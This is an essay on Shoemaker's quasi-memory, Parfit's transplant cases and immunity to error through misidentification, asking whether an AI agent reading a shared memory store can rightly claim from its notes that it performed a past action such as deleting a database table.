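# Quasi-memory and shared memory stores: can an AI agent know from memory what it did?

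## Memory-based claims and the records AI agents keep

Quasi-memory is access to a past event that is like remembering it, except that someone else may have originally experienced or done it. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the notion in *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) to find out how much of what people know about their own histories depends on each of them remembering only one life. Derek Parfit later used it in his work on personal identity. For people the case is hypothetical, because nobody yet receives memories from anyone else. But many AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software) work from stored records that people, other agents or other copies of the same model may have written.

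Suppose an agent manages a company's database. Its user asks about the staging table, which holds incoming data until someone checks it and moves it into the permanent tables. The agent searches its notes, finds the line "I dropped the staging table at 14:02" (dropping a table means deleting it), and tells the user, "I dropped the staging table."

An agent's claim, based on a line in its notes, that "I deleted the table" can fail in three ways. First, the table may still exist because the database rejected the command after the line was written. Second, the table may be gone, but another agent that shares the notes may have run the command and written the line. Third, even if everyone agrees on what happened to the table and who ran the command, it may be unclear whether "I" includes earlier sessions. For example, yesterday's session of the agent may have deleted the table, while today's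 session, with the same model and the same notes, is answering the user.

Only the second agent's case is plainly a misidentification. The deletion happened, the line was true when its author wrote it, and the agent is wrong only about who did it. This error is misattribution, which means assigning a real action to the wrong agent. An agent that never made this error could still report an action that never took place, such as a deletion that the database had refused. Likewise, philosophers who call a judgment immune to misidentification do not mean that it is infallible. Coliva and Palmira (2024), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, give the example of someone who says "I have a toothache" when the pain is in the gum. The speaker has mistaken what the feeling is but cannot be mistaken about who has it.

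The problem of what "I" covers is less familiar, because in ordinary speech the word seems unable to refer to the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives the usual rule, which goes back to David Kaplan, that an occurrence of "I" refers to the person who produces it. It also gives an awkward case in which I pin a note reading "I am not here now" to the door of a colleague who is at home ill. I produced the "I", but it seems to refer to my colleague. A stored line has a similar problem, because the reader no longer has the situation that gave "I" its reference and has to supply one.

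With a language model, the reader may know exactly what produced the line and still not know what to count as its producer. It could be one instance (a running copy of the model with its own text to work from), the model that many instances share, or the whole arrangement of model and notes that the user knows by a single name. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity of ordinary agents, partly because it is unclear whether two agents that share a model and draw on partly overlapping stores of notes are two agents or two views of one system. How to classify today's claim about yesterday's deletion depends on what "I" refers to. If "I" includes every session that works from those notes, the claim is true. If it refers only to the present instance, the claim is false and is a misidentification after all.

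### Immunity to error through misidentification

A judgment "I was F", made on given grounds, is immune to error through misidentification if a person cannot know on those grounds that someone was F and be wrong only in thinking that they were that person. Shoemaker explains the idea with two reports made from memory. The first is "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached". This report can be false even if the speaker's memory is complete and accurate, because the man who shouted may only have looked and sounded like John. The speaker may have mistaken him for John at the time and still believe it was John, or may remember the man correctly but have since misidentified him as John.

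The other report is "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached". This too can be false, since people misremember what they did. But according to Shoemaker, a speaker who has a full and accurate memory of the shouting cannot be mistaken in thinking that he was the one who shouted.

He allows exceptions. A man might say "I blushed when Jones made that remark" because he remembers seeing someone blush in a mirror, someone he took to be himself. If it was actually his identical twin, the claim is false even though nothing is wrong with his memory. He could have made the same mistake at the time, by knowing that someone was blushing but wrongly taking that person to be himself. In general, a memory claim is immune to this kind of error if and only if the judgment it preserves was immune.

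So whether a claim is immune depends on its grounds, not just its wording. Coliva and Palmira illustrate this with "My legs are crossed". Someone who says this after looking in a mirror may be looking at someone else's legs. Someone who says it because of how their legs feel may be wrong about the crossing (perhaps one calf is only brushing the other knee) but not about whose legs they are. Coliva and Palmira count as grounds whatever explains why the person made the judgment, whether or not the person consciously reasoned that way. The same should apply to an agent, whose claim may depend on the assumption that it wrote a particular line, even if that step appears nowhere in its output.

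Shoemaker counts a mistaken report about oneself as a misidentification only if the speaker knows of a particular person that the report is true of. Suppose Jones says "You are a fool" and I wrongly think he is talking to me. By this rule, my later report that Jones called me a fool is not a misidentification, because I know only that he called someone a fool. In the mirror case, I see a particular man. An unsigned log line is closer to Jones's remark, since its reader learns that something deleted the table but has no particular candidate in view.

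Later writers use a wider notion that covers such cases. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with James Pryor, a judgment that one was F is immune only if nothing could undercut one's evidence for it without also undercutting one's evidence that someone was F. The definition above follows this wider notion, which also gives a usable test. If the agent learns that three other agents write to its notes, it has less reason to say "I dropped the staging table" but just as much reason to say that somebody did.

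Immunity can also be de facto, meaning that the error does not occur in the actual world, or logical, the stronger kind, meaning that the error is impossible in any world. Coliva and Palmira read Shoemaker as holding that memory gives only de facto immunity, because a person's memory impressions do come from that person's own past but might not in a world with quasi-memory. Gareth Evans, his main opponent on this point, held that the immunity is logical. A developer can easily give an AI agent de facto immunity by keeping its notes private, so that they contain nobody else's actions. The agent loses that immunity once someone connects a second agent to the same notes.

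### Where the record can sit

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It keeps no record of its own between calls, so, as Perrier and Bennett put it, a query and its response stand alone unless someone puts the earlier text back in. Whatever an agent reports about 14:02 must therefore come from a specific source, and there are five main possible sources.

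The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model turns input into output. Developers write to them by choosing the training text and running the training. An ordinary conversation doesn't change them, and all instances of a model run from the same weights. The weights contain no record of who wrote what. Training combines an enormous number of texts into one set of numbers, and Perrier and Bennett consider it difficult or impossible at present to say where in a model a given memory is located. A model trained on thousands of engineers' reports about deleted tables might produce another such report that no one could trace to a specific line of text.

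The context is the text the model can read while producing its next output. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, results from software tools, and the model's own earlier output. The company that runs the model may also add text. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the September 2026 documentation of a feature for the company's Claude models, gives an instruction that Anthropic's system inserts automatically whenever a developer switches the feature on. The instruction tells the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might disappear at any moment.

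Chat systems roughly mark authorship in the context. They divide the text into turns, and the application that assembles the text labels each turn as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. A label identifies a kind of participant rather than an individual, and it may describe only how the text arrived. For example, when an agent opens a file of notes, the contents arrive as a tool result, no matter who wrote the file.

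Contexts have a maximum length, so a long exchange may undergo compaction, in which a summary replaces the older text. *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation's 2026 survey of memory products, describes the summary as a lossy boundary and warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive in it after the supporting material has gone. Names are easily lost this way. If the summary mentions a deletion but not which process ran the command, the agent can tell from it only that the deletion happened.

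The key-value cache holds the internal states a model keeps for text it has already processed. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares another list, the query, with all the stored keys and takes an average of the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. Storing the keys and values saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The model computes the contents of the cache itself, from whatever text is in the context. The software that runs the model can save the cache, load it again, or reuse it for a second request that begins with the same text, but users and agents do not normally edit it. The cache has no field for an author. It reflects authorship only through the turn labels, which affect its numbers because the model processes them along with the rest of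 the text.

A scratchpad is a working document that one or more agents read and write during a task. (Some researchers also use the word for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is part of the context.) Any agent with access can write to a shared scratchpad, and often people and tools can too. Whether an entry names its author depends on the designer, since a plain text file accepts unsigned lines.

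The staging-table line most likely sits in a memory store, a set of records outside the model that software retrieves and copies into the context. For Perrier and Bennett, such a store is "just another form of context", because it leaves the model unchanged and supplies more text to read. This describes the mechanism correctly but leaves open whether reading a stored line amounts to remembering. Products differ in how the records are written. According to AAIF, OpenAI offers developers durable conversation records that include messages, tool calls and tool outputs, while Mem0 and LangMem extract facts from conversations and store those. In an extraction system, the stored sentence may have been written by the extracting software, which neither took part in the conversation nor carried out the action.

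With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude can ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a directory, and the developer's application carries out each request on storage that the developer controls. The application and anything else with access to the storage can also write to the files. When Claude views a file, the format Anthropic recommends includes the file's path, line numbers and text, but has no field for who wrote it. Developers can return different text, so they could add one.

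The same documentation suggests a routine for software projects that run over many sessions. The first session sets up a progress log, and each later session begins by reading the log and ends by updating it. A session should mark a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test. This is a sensible safeguard against logging work that never happened, but it doesn't show a later session which earlier session, if any, did the work.

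Some products keep what people write and what the model writes in separate files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, people write the instruction files and Claude writes its own "auto memory" notes, according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*. A reader can therefore tell whether a person or the model wrote an entry, but cannot tell from the separation alone which session of the model wrote it.

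In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, each session starts with an empty context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that appears to the agent as a directory, which it reads and writes with ordinary file tools. Several agents can share one store with different access rights, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic's technical reference describes a version history that identifies who performed each operation, by user, service account, API key or session. AAIF asks for a similar record in any shared store, showing which user, agent, source or tool produced each entry.

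The version history would still not settle the staging-table claim by itself. It is separate from the text of the file, so an agent that opens the file may see an unsigned line unless the developer also provides the history. Several programs can use the same API key, and any of them could have written an entry recorded under it. A session identifier is more exact, but it identifies only the session that wrote the line, and that session may have copied a report of a command that another session ran.

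## Shoemaker's quasi-memory and the blood transfusion case

Shoemaker's notion grew out of an old dispute about what makes someone the same person over time. Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that consciousness does, whether or not the body or soul stays the same, and that a person's identity reaches back as far as their consciousness of past actions. If the mayor of Queinborough shared Socrates's consciousness, he and Socrates would be one person. Socrates awake and Socrates asleep would be two people if the waking Socrates had no consciousness of the sleeper's thoughts, and Locke held that punishing him for those thoughts would then be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

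Later philosophers have often read Locke's "consciousness" of past actions as memory, although Roache points out in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* that Locke never explicitly said that identity consists in memory alone. On the resulting theory, someone today is the person who did something years ago because they remember doing it.

In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), Butler objected that Locke's account implies that people have done only what they can remember. His more famous objection was that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" it, just as knowledge presupposes truth. Knowing that it rained last night does not make it true that it rained. Likewise, someone who remembers shutting a gate must already be the person who shut it, so remembering cannot make them that person.

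The charge of circularity, as Noonan explains it in *Personal Identity*, concerns what a person must find out before they can tell a real memory from a seeming one. Suppose a hypnotist gives me a seeming memory of a toothache that is exactly like your true memory of your first toothache. I do not remember your toothache, and the obvious reason is that the toothache was yours. If telling real memories from seeming ones always requires finding out whose experience it was, nobody can use real memory to explain what makes a past experience someone's own. The theory is not at fault merely because remembering an action entails having done it, since a correct definition has to supply conditions that entail what it defines.

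Noonan doubts that Butler had anything so sophisticated in mind. Still, according to *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (Buford 2009), most of those sympathetic to Locke accepted Butler's criticism and looked for a Lockean theory that would avoid it. Shoemaker was one of them.

His second reason for looking closely at memory was that people do not seem to work out which of the actions they remember are their own. Someone who remembers locking the front door does not compare the remembered person's coat and height with their own before concluding "I locked it". Butler had already observed that a person who reflects on a past action of his own is as certain who did it as that it was done. Shoemaker had emphasized this in earlier work, where he held that memory gives people knowledge of their own pasts without any criterion of identity, meaning any test for whether someone at one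 time is the same person as someone at another.

But this special access to one's own past might just be a fact about the word "remember". In 1941 the philosopher H. P. Grice pointed out that if "memory" means knowledge of one's own past experiences, then it is trivially true that people remember only their own. Under what Shoemaker calls the previous awareness condition, a person can remember an event only if they were aware of it when it happened. To find out whether anything important depends on this condition, he replaces memory with quasi-memory, which requires only that somebody was aware of the event, and works out what people could still know.

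### Quasi-memory that only has to match

In the weak version, a quasi-memory must correspond in content to a past state of awareness of the event, and the person who has it must not have inferred it from present evidence such as diaries, photographs or rock strata. It must also correspond to the right kind of state, so a quasi-memory of firing a gun corresponds to the state of someone firing one, and a quasi-memory of hearing a gun go off corresponds to the state of someone within earshot. This version does not require the past state to have caused the present one. Ordinary memory meets these requirements, so it is a special case of quasi-memory, and in the actual world it is the only case.

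Shoemaker distinguishes between quasi-remembering an action "from the inside" and "from the outside". A quasi-memory is from the inside if the matching state belonged to the person who did the action, and from the outside if it belonged to someone who watched another person do it. With ordinary memory, a person can remember an action from the inside only if they did it, which is why "I shouted", said from memory, is immune to error through misidentification.

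The immunity disappears with the weaker condition. A man might quasi-remember shouting from the inside, accurately and in full, because his present state matches that of somebody who shouted, and that somebody might be a stranger. If he says "I shouted", he is right about the shouting and wrong only about who did it. The same goes for a past pain, thought or decision. *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006) puts the consequence in terms of inference: from a quasi-memory of doing something, I can conclude that somebody did it, but whether that person was me is a further question. (Morgan, in *Memory without identity*, sides with Evans in denying that such cases threaten the immunity of memory.)

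Quasi-memories of an action seen from the outside allow the same mistake that the blushing man made at the mirror. People could quasi-remember their own actions as a bystander saw them, so a woman who quasi-remembers seeing her twin climb a wall might mistake the climber for herself.

These errors about "I" are part of a much larger loss. Suppose a man remembers an explosion in front of a certain building. Even if his memory is perfect, his report could be false, because an exactly similar building may stand somewhere else. People don't ordinarily worry that the man has mistaken a duplicate of New York for New York. Shoemaker asks what entitles them to dismiss this possibility, since no one has searched, or could search, the universe for a second New York. He answers that they know there is no duplicate anywhere the man could have been. The man can only remember what he was there to witness,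 so a duplicate in a remote galaxy doesn't matter.

With weak quasi-memory it does matter, because the matching state could have belonged to anyone, anywhere, at any past time. Even someone whose quasi-memories were almost always accurate would therefore have no right to report them using names such as "New York" or words such as "here" and "I". That person could say only that an event of some type once happened to a thing of some type, near things of various other types. No number of such statements would show that the thing in one was the same as the thing in another.

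Shoemaker considers one way a quasi-rememberer might recover his own history. He might notice that a very recent quasi-memory closely resembles what he now sees, conclude that he was the one who saw the earlier scene, and work back from there, one matching scene at a time. Shoemaker replies that the quasi-remembered scene might be a duplicate of the present one. The quasi-rememberer cannot simply assume that duplicates are rare, because he could learn how rare they are only if he could already recognise the same place twice, which is the ability he is trying to acquire.

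### Doing X and then doing Y

Most surprisingly, the loss extends to remembered sequences of actions. When someone with ordinary memory says "I remember doing X and then doing Y", it makes no sense to accept the memory as accurate and then ask whether one person did both. Shoemaker argues that with weak quasi-memory the question does make sense.

Carla unlocks a stable (X). Immediately afterwards, at time *t*₁, Anna leads out a horse (Y), and while she does so she has an accurate quasi-memory, from the inside, of the unlocking. Her state of mind at *t*₁ therefore includes the unlocking as something just done and the leading out as something she is doing. Later, at *t*₂, Ben has a quasi-memory that matches Anna's entire state at *t*₁, so he quasi-remembers, from the inside, unlocking the stable and then leading out the horse.

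Ben's quasi-memory is accurate by the only standard the weak version provides, because it corresponds to a past state that was knowledge. If he says "I did both", he is wrong. If he is careful about "I" and says only that whoever unlocked the stable also led out the horse, he is still wrong, and the error still doesn't come from his quasi-memory. Anna could have made the same mistake at *t*₁.

The same reasoning applies to watching events as well as to doing things. A person might quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle and then from the middle to the bottom. If this were ordinary memory, one observer would have seen both halves in succession, which would help to show that there was one stone on one hill. In weak quasi-memory, the halves may come from two observers in two places, so perhaps no stone ever rolled all the way down any hill. The same doubt affects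 every quasi-memory of an event that takes time, because any such event has earlier and later parts.

So the previous awareness condition is more than a rule for using the word "remember". Without it or a replacement, people would lose most of what memory can teach them about the world, as well as their special access to their own pasts. Shoemaker therefore tries to replace it.

### The causal version and M-type chains

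If I remember a fire, I do so because I saw the fire. Shoemaker assumes, while granting that it is controversial, that this "because" is causal and that it is part of what remembering means. His second version of quasi-memory has the same requirement. A quasi-memory must match a past state of awareness, and that past state must also have caused it in an appropriate way. The past state may still have belonged to someone else. (He writes this version with a subscript *c*. Below, "quasi-memory" means the causal version unless the text says otherwise.)

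The causal requirement recovers much of what the weak version lost. If causes work through continuous chains in space and time, then the event must have happened somewhere from which a chain could reach the present quasi-memory. An investigator could find out exactly when and where by following the chain back. The duplicate New York in another galaxy is ruled out unless a chain leads from it. But if a cause could act across gaps of any size, learning that a quasi-memory had a cause somewhere would be no more useful than learning that it had a match somewhere.

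A cause does not by itself rule out the mistake about the stable. Carla's unlocking might cause Anna's quasi-memory, and Anna's state might then cause Ben's. But we could then trace the causes of Ben's state back to Anna and Carla.

Not every causal chain from an event to later knowledge of it amounts to memory. For example, someone may forget an event and then hear about it from a friend he once told about it. Shoemaker uses the term "M-type causal chain" for the kind of chain that produces actual remembering, but he allows it to connect the states of different people. He gives no general account of what makes a chain M-type, and thinks it is easier to decide in particular cases.

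For the rest of his argument, he defines a person's total mental state at a time as everything in the person's mind at that time, including memories and quasi-memories. Two total mental states are directly M-connected if the later one contains a quasi-memory that an M-type chain links to a matching state of awareness in the earlier one. They are M-connected if they are directly M-connected or if each is M-connected to some third total mental state.

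The indirect connection allows for forgetting. Suppose a woman of eighty remembers her wedding at thirty but has forgotten her first day at school at six, which she still remembered at thirty. Her states at eighty and at six are M-connected through her state at thirty. Under the definition, two states that exist at the same moment are also M-connected if both lead back to one earlier state.

Branching happens when one M-type chain splits and produces quasi-memories in two minds that exist at the same time, or when chains from two minds that existed at the same time merge and produce quasi-memories in one. As far as anyone knows, neither happens in the actual world. Shoemaker holds that in any world without branching, M-connected states always belong to the same person. If so, whatever a person quasi-remembers in such a world is something that person experienced or did. The previous awareness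 condition is then satisfied, and quasi-memory is simply memory.

On this account, it is sufficient for being the same person as someone in the past that a *non-branching* M-type chain links one's quasi-memory to that person's past state. The restriction to non-branching chains answers Bernard Williams's objection that any number of people might have memory claims that fit a single life, though only one of them could be the person who lived it. Many people could have quasi-memories that lead back to one person only if the chain branched.

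It also gives Shoemaker his reply to the charge of circularity. He imagines a patient, Brownson, who has Robinson's body and the transplanted brain of a man named Brown, and who wakes up making memory claims that fit Brown's life. This fit is poor evidence that Brownson is Brown, and it would beg the question to say that he "retains" Brown's knowledge. But given what people know about the brain's role in memory, there is reason to think that if Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson would now seem to remember different things. This establishes a causal link of the right kind, so Brownson quasi-remembers Brown's experiences. There is also good reason to think that nobody else's memories lead back to Brown's life in the same way. Shoemaker concludes from these points that Brownson is Brown, without having assumed that they are the same person.

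Philosophers disagree about whether this answers Butler's objection. John McDowell argues that the newer theories remain open to the same kind of objection, but Buford criticises his position. Noonan thinks the problem lies in the phrase "M-type". He imagines a world in which children occasionally have accurate quasi-memories of their mothers' lives from before the children were born, but don't inherit their mothers' abilities or characters. Nobody would say that mother and child were one person. In most families Shoemaker's theory gives the same answer, because the chain has branched if the mother is still alive or there are several children.

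But suppose a mother dies giving birth to her only child. The chain has not split, because only the child now has the quasi-memories. Two chains have not merged either, because the child had no experiences of its own during the years it quasi-remembers. Shoemaker must then either accept that the child is the mother or deny that the chain between them is M-type. Noonan argues that the only reason to deny it would be that we already believe they are two people, and in that case the theory has used personal identity to decide which chains count.

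This is a serious objection. Shoemaker could try to exclude the child's quasi-memories on physical grounds, for example because they did not come through the organ that normally carries a person's memories. But to avoid circularity, he would need the general account of M-type chains that he declined to give. Noonan's case also matters to anyone who only wants to know whether to trust "I did this", because if quasi-memories can pass to a new person without branching, showing that a chain has not branched does not establish who acted.

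### Fission, fusion and transfusion

Shoemaker next considers worlds where chains do branch, beginning with people who divide like amoebas. Jones splits into two people, the narrator of the example and Jones II. Both quasi-remember Jones's actions from the inside, and nobody else does. They cannot both be Jones, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people who may be in different towns. Any objection to identifying one of them with Jones applies equally to the other.

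In fusion, the reverse of fission, Brown and Smith merge into a single person who quasi-remembers both of their lives from the inside. There are equally serious objections to saying that this person is Brown and to saying that he is Smith.

In such a world, a person who quasi-remembers an action from the inside may not have done it. But Shoemaker finds that something close to the old guarantee still holds: the person did it if anyone now alive did. This is true of Jones's two offshoots, because if anyone alive is Jones, it is one of them, and their claims are equally good. It is also true of the product of the fusion, who is Brown or Smith if anyone is.

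He then describes a world in which even this fails. Suppose that blood chemically stores memories that in the actual world depend on the brain, and that someone who receives a transfusion sometimes acquires a few quasi-memories, from the inside, of things the donor did. A patient who has never been in a boat might wake up after surgery quasi-remembering rowing across a lake. The donor, who is alive in the next room, did the rowing. The patient quasi-remembers it just as the donor does, but no one would say that the patient did it, or that the patient's quasi-memory means the donor didn't.

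Shoemaker compares the chains to rivers. Fusion is like a river with two forks of equal width, where neither fork is the better candidate for being the river upstream. The transfusion is like a small tributary that brings in water from elsewhere. The main stream is the same river above and below the junction. Likewise, the patient remains the person he was before the operation, with a few of someone else's actions added to his own.

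### The two principles that survive

Shoemaker uses these cases to identify a weaker form of special access that he thinks people would have in any possible world. It consists of two principles.

If a person quasi-remembers an action or event, we can presume that the same person did the action or experienced the event, unless there is evidence that the M-type chain between the past event and the quasi-memory branched.

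Unless there is evidence to the contrary, someone who quasi-remembers an action from the inside is entitled to think that they are more likely to have done it than any other particular person.

The presumption can apply to a single quasi-memory. It requires that the quasi-memory come from an M-type chain, and that such a chain stay within a single life unless it branches. Noonan's case of the mother and child casts doubt on the second condition. The presumption is also reliable only to the extent that branching would leave evidence. Our general knowledge that chains never branch supports it in the actual world. But in the world of the transfusions, a patient who was unconscious throughout the operation and whose doctors kept no records might have no evidence of branching, and that lack of evidence would be a poor reason for him to believe that he had once rowed across a lake.

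The comparison assumes that at any time a person's own memories outnumber the quasi-memories from any one donor. It does not assume that they outnumber the quasi-memories from all the donors together. Suppose a patient has 1,000 quasi-memories of actions from the inside, 400 from his own past and 30 from each of twenty donors. If he picks one at random and knows nothing else about it, the chance that he did the action is 40 per cent, and the chance that any particular donor did it is 3 per cent. He should therefore think that he is more likely to have done it than any other particular person, but that there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else did.

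The same figures raise a problem for the presumption. A patient who knows them has no evidence that the chain behind this particular quasi-memory branched, but he knows that most of the chains behind his quasi-memories did. If that counts as evidence, he can no longer rely on the presumption and has only the comparison left. If it doesn't, he may presume that he did something that someone else probably did.

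How one sorts the sources also matters. Suppose all twenty transfusions turn out to have come from one donor under different names. The patient's quasi-memories are unchanged, but 600 of them turn out to come from one other person and 400 from himself, so the comparison's assumption fails. Shoemaker rules out such an exception because, in his view, a tributary that supplied more quasi-memories than the person's own past would be the main stream. It would follow that the patient is no longer the person he was before the transfusions, and that the past he now counts as his own is the donor's.

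That is hard to accept where memory is only a small part of what has continued. A man who had lost nearly all his memories in an accident might have a dozen left and gain twenty from one transfusion. He would have the same body, and perhaps the same habits and temperament, yet by a count of quasi-memories the donor would have become the main stream. So the comparison is secure only if counting quasi-memories settles which past belongs to a person. Otherwise, it is an empirical claim about how many entries in a given memory come from each source, and it may be false of a log shared by many instances of one model.

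Shoemaker thinks the kind of doubt a person can have also shows that special access survives. Suppose I quasi-remember seeing a canary and wonder whether it was I who saw it. He argues that I can sensibly ask only whether the chain branched, because I am already taking for granted that I quasi-remember the seeing. I do not compare the remembered observer's features with my own. If I am wrong, I have a false belief about the history of my quasi-memory, whereas a mistake about whether *John* saw the canary would be the ordinary kind, in which I confuse John with someone else.

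Noonan accepts part of this. People who ask whether a quasi-remembered experience was their own already have some evidence that it was, which they lack when they ask the same question about somebody else. But if quasi-memories can pass between people without branching, checking for branching is not enough. A person in that world would have to consider how closely the quasi-remembered individual resembled them and how many other causal links connected their present state of mind to that individual's. They would consider much the same things when identifying anybody else, and Noonan concludes that people's special access to their own pasts is a contingent fact about human beings.

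In real life, hardly anyone has to ask whether an experience they remember from the inside was their own. The closest exception may be R.B., a patient whom Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described in 2012. After a car hit him at forty-three, he could recall particular scenes from his life, and when and where they took place, but said he did not feel he owned the memories. Klein and Nichols inferred that a memory can be separated from the sense that it is one's own. Roache argues that their description is implausible and that R.B.'s memories were not ordinary memories lacking only this feeling. Even if Klein and Nichols were right, the case would show only that a person can have a memory without feeling that he owns it. The scenes came from R.B.'s own past, so it would not be a case of misidentification or of a quasi-memory of somebody else's life.

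Shoemaker ends by doubting how far the concept of a person would survive in a world where people often divided. Remorse, in the ordinary sense, is for one's own actions. But someone in that world might quasi-remember a cruel act from the inside and then learn that another offshoot of the same person quasi-remembers it too, so neither can claim to be the one who did it. Shoemaker finds it incredible that this discovery should remove all remorse. He thinks people in such a world would care in this way about roughly whatever past they could quasi-remember, including things they had not done.

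## Parfit's transplanted memory of Venice and the dispute over misidentification

Shoemaker's transfusion patients may not know that some of their quasi-memories began in another person's life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a recipient who does know. Jane has agreed to let surgeons copy into her brain some of Paul's memory traces, the physical changes in the brain that store long-term memories. When she wakes up, she seems to remember walking across a marble square, hearing pigeons and gulls, and looking over green water at a white church in front of a dark thundercloud.

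Jane recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes to Venice. She also seems to remember a flash of lightning that forked and struck both the church's bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. When she asks Paul, he remembers it too, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concludes that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion, because she now knows how the lightning looked to Paul.

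Parfit uses the case to answer Butler's charge of circularity. On his definition, a person has an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if:

1. the person seems to remember having it,
2. someone did have it, and
3. the apparent memory depends on it causally, in the right kind of way.

The second condition allows the "someone" to be Paul.

Parfit accepts that one person's mental life may include a few quasi-memories of another's, whereas Shoemaker looks for a kind of causal chain that always stays within one life. Parfit bases identity partly on overlapping chains of many connections. A person is strongly connected by quasi-memory from one day to the next if there are at least half as many direct connections as in most actual lives. If the usual number were 1,000, Jane would need 500 connections with the Jane of yesterday, and a dozen scenes from Paul's trip would make no difference.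 Parfit also counts other kinds of psychological continuity, such as the link between forming an intention and later acting on it. This partly answers Noonan's case of the child who quasi-remembers its dead mother's life, since the child does not inherit her character or abilities.

### What Jane can learn about Paul

Jane's quasi-memories give her knowledge of Paul's life only if she knows roughly how she came to have them. Otherwise, she would have to conclude either that she had once been to Venice or that something was wrong with her memory. People with ordinary memories do not need to know anything about memory traces to know about their own past.

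One objection is that her apparent memory is partly false even if every detail of the scene is right, because it presents her as the person who saw the lightning. On this view, if she seems to remember a child running towards her, she seems to remember *herself* seeing the child. Parfit thinks we could deny this, because in a dream a man can seem to see himself running towards the point he is looking from. A remembered scene can therefore have a point of view without placing the rememberer there.

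But he is willing to grant the objection, because Jane doesn't have to believe everything her apparent memory presents. When people remember an experience, they believe that, unless they are deluded, it was their own. Parfit argues that this belief is separable from the memory, and that people who had other people's quasi-memories would stop forming it automatically. Jane would know at once that she had not shaved a beard while seeing Paul's face in the mirror. In other cases she might have to work out who had the experience, and she might fail. For example, she might vividly seem to remember hearing a tune but be unable to tell whether she or Paul had heard it.

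In another of Parfit's examples, a machine records every cell of a man on Earth and builds an exact copy of him on Mars. Just before the man presses the button, he thinks, "Snow is falling." The copy wakes up seeming to remember having just had this thought, and then thinks, "So it must be cold." He believes that he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. As in Shoemaker's case of the stable, the copy is wrong about whether one person did two things in succession, and nothing in his state of mind would reveal the error.

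### Evans and McDowell

Gareth Evans had already answered Shoemaker in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and his answer also applies to Jane. Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, explains that for Evans, any apparent memory of doing something is necessarily an apparent memory of doing it oneself. On this view, coining the term "quasi-memory" cannot change what these states present. A transplant would therefore give the recipient systematic illusions about her own past, not a way of knowing about someone else's.

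Suppose the fuel gauge in Ruth's car picks up the signal from another car's tank. It reads half full, which is right for the other car but wrong for hers. Ruth has a false reading of her own tank; she hasn't learned that some car is half full and then mistaken that car for hers. If a mechanic tells her only that the reading is wrong, she has no reason to think that a half-full tank exists somewhere else. According to Morgan, Evans made a similar point about memory. Someone who learns that their memory judgment "I was on a ship" is false would only be guessing if they fell back on "someone was on a ship."

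Once Ruth knows about the crossed signal, she can use her gauge to check the other car's fuel. Jane is in the same position, and Evans can agree that she learns something about Paul. But she learns it from the apparent memory together with what she knows about the operation, and she isn't inclined to say "I saw the lightning". Misidentification requires both knowing that someone saw the lightning and mistakenly thinking that it was oneself. Jane would make that mistake only if she didn't know about the operation, and then she wouldn't know that anyone saw the lightning.

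Jane's memory of the tune is a better case for Parfit. She knows that either she or Paul heard it. If she guesses that she did and is wrong, she has misidentified the listener. Evans could still reply that her guess rests on what she knows about the operation as well as on memory. But if transplants were common, people might treat all their apparent memories as possibly someone else's, and their ordinary judgments from memory would then be open to misidentification.

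Evidence other than knowledge of an operation could also support falling back on "someone did this". Parfit imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember living as a Celtic warrior and burying a bracelet, shaped like two fighting dragons, beside a particular megalith. Archaeologists find the bracelet there, in earth that nobody has disturbed for 2,000 years. If most people could make similar predictions and archaeologists kept confirming them, Parfit thinks we might have to accept that people had quasi-memories of past lives, even if we had found no physical link. The fallback would then be reasonable, but its support would come from the archaeologists' finds as well as from the apparent memories.

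Evans's view suggests one way to defend McDowell's claim that the newer theories of personal identity still face an objection like Butler's. If an apparent memory always presents the past as one's own, perhaps Jane can understand her quasi-memory of Venice only as an ordinary memory that needs correcting. The concept of quasi-memory would then depend on the concept of memory, which already includes identity.

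This argument shows at most which concept people must learn first. A child may have to learn what a gauge shows about the car it is in before understanding a crossed signal, but we can describe the signal without mentioning whose car it is in. Roache makes a similar separation in *A Defence of Quasi-Memory*, holding that whether the rememberer did the action depends on what personal identity consists in. Buford criticises McDowell on other grounds, using Annalisa Coliva's distinction between two types of immunity to misidentification.

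### Does memory presuppose an identity?

Coliva and Crispin Wright try to preserve something from both Shoemaker and Evans by distinguishing the grounds of a judgment from its background presuppositions. A judgment depends on its background presuppositions for its justification, although the thinker does not reason from them. In Wright's example, someone looks out of a window and judges that there is a jay in the crab apple tree. She doesn't reason from the premise that her eyes are working properly, but if she came to doubt that they were, she would have to give up the judgment.

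Coliva treats "I was in Scotland five years ago" in the same way. Evans is right that the speaker does not reason from the belief "I am the person from whose past this memory impression derives", and she would not mention it if asked how she knew. But if she learned that this belief was false, she could not rationally go on claiming to have been in Scotland. So Shoemaker is right that the claim depends on an identity. The identity holds only because memories never move between people, so memory has de facto immunity but not logical immunity.

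Morgan objects that Coliva's test finds such identities everywhere. If I judge that an object is red and later doubt that this object's redness led to my judgment, I will give up the judgment. By the same test, "I am in pain" would presuppose that I am the person whose pain led to my judgment. Yet those who say that memory lacks logical immunity usually say that "I am in pain" has it.

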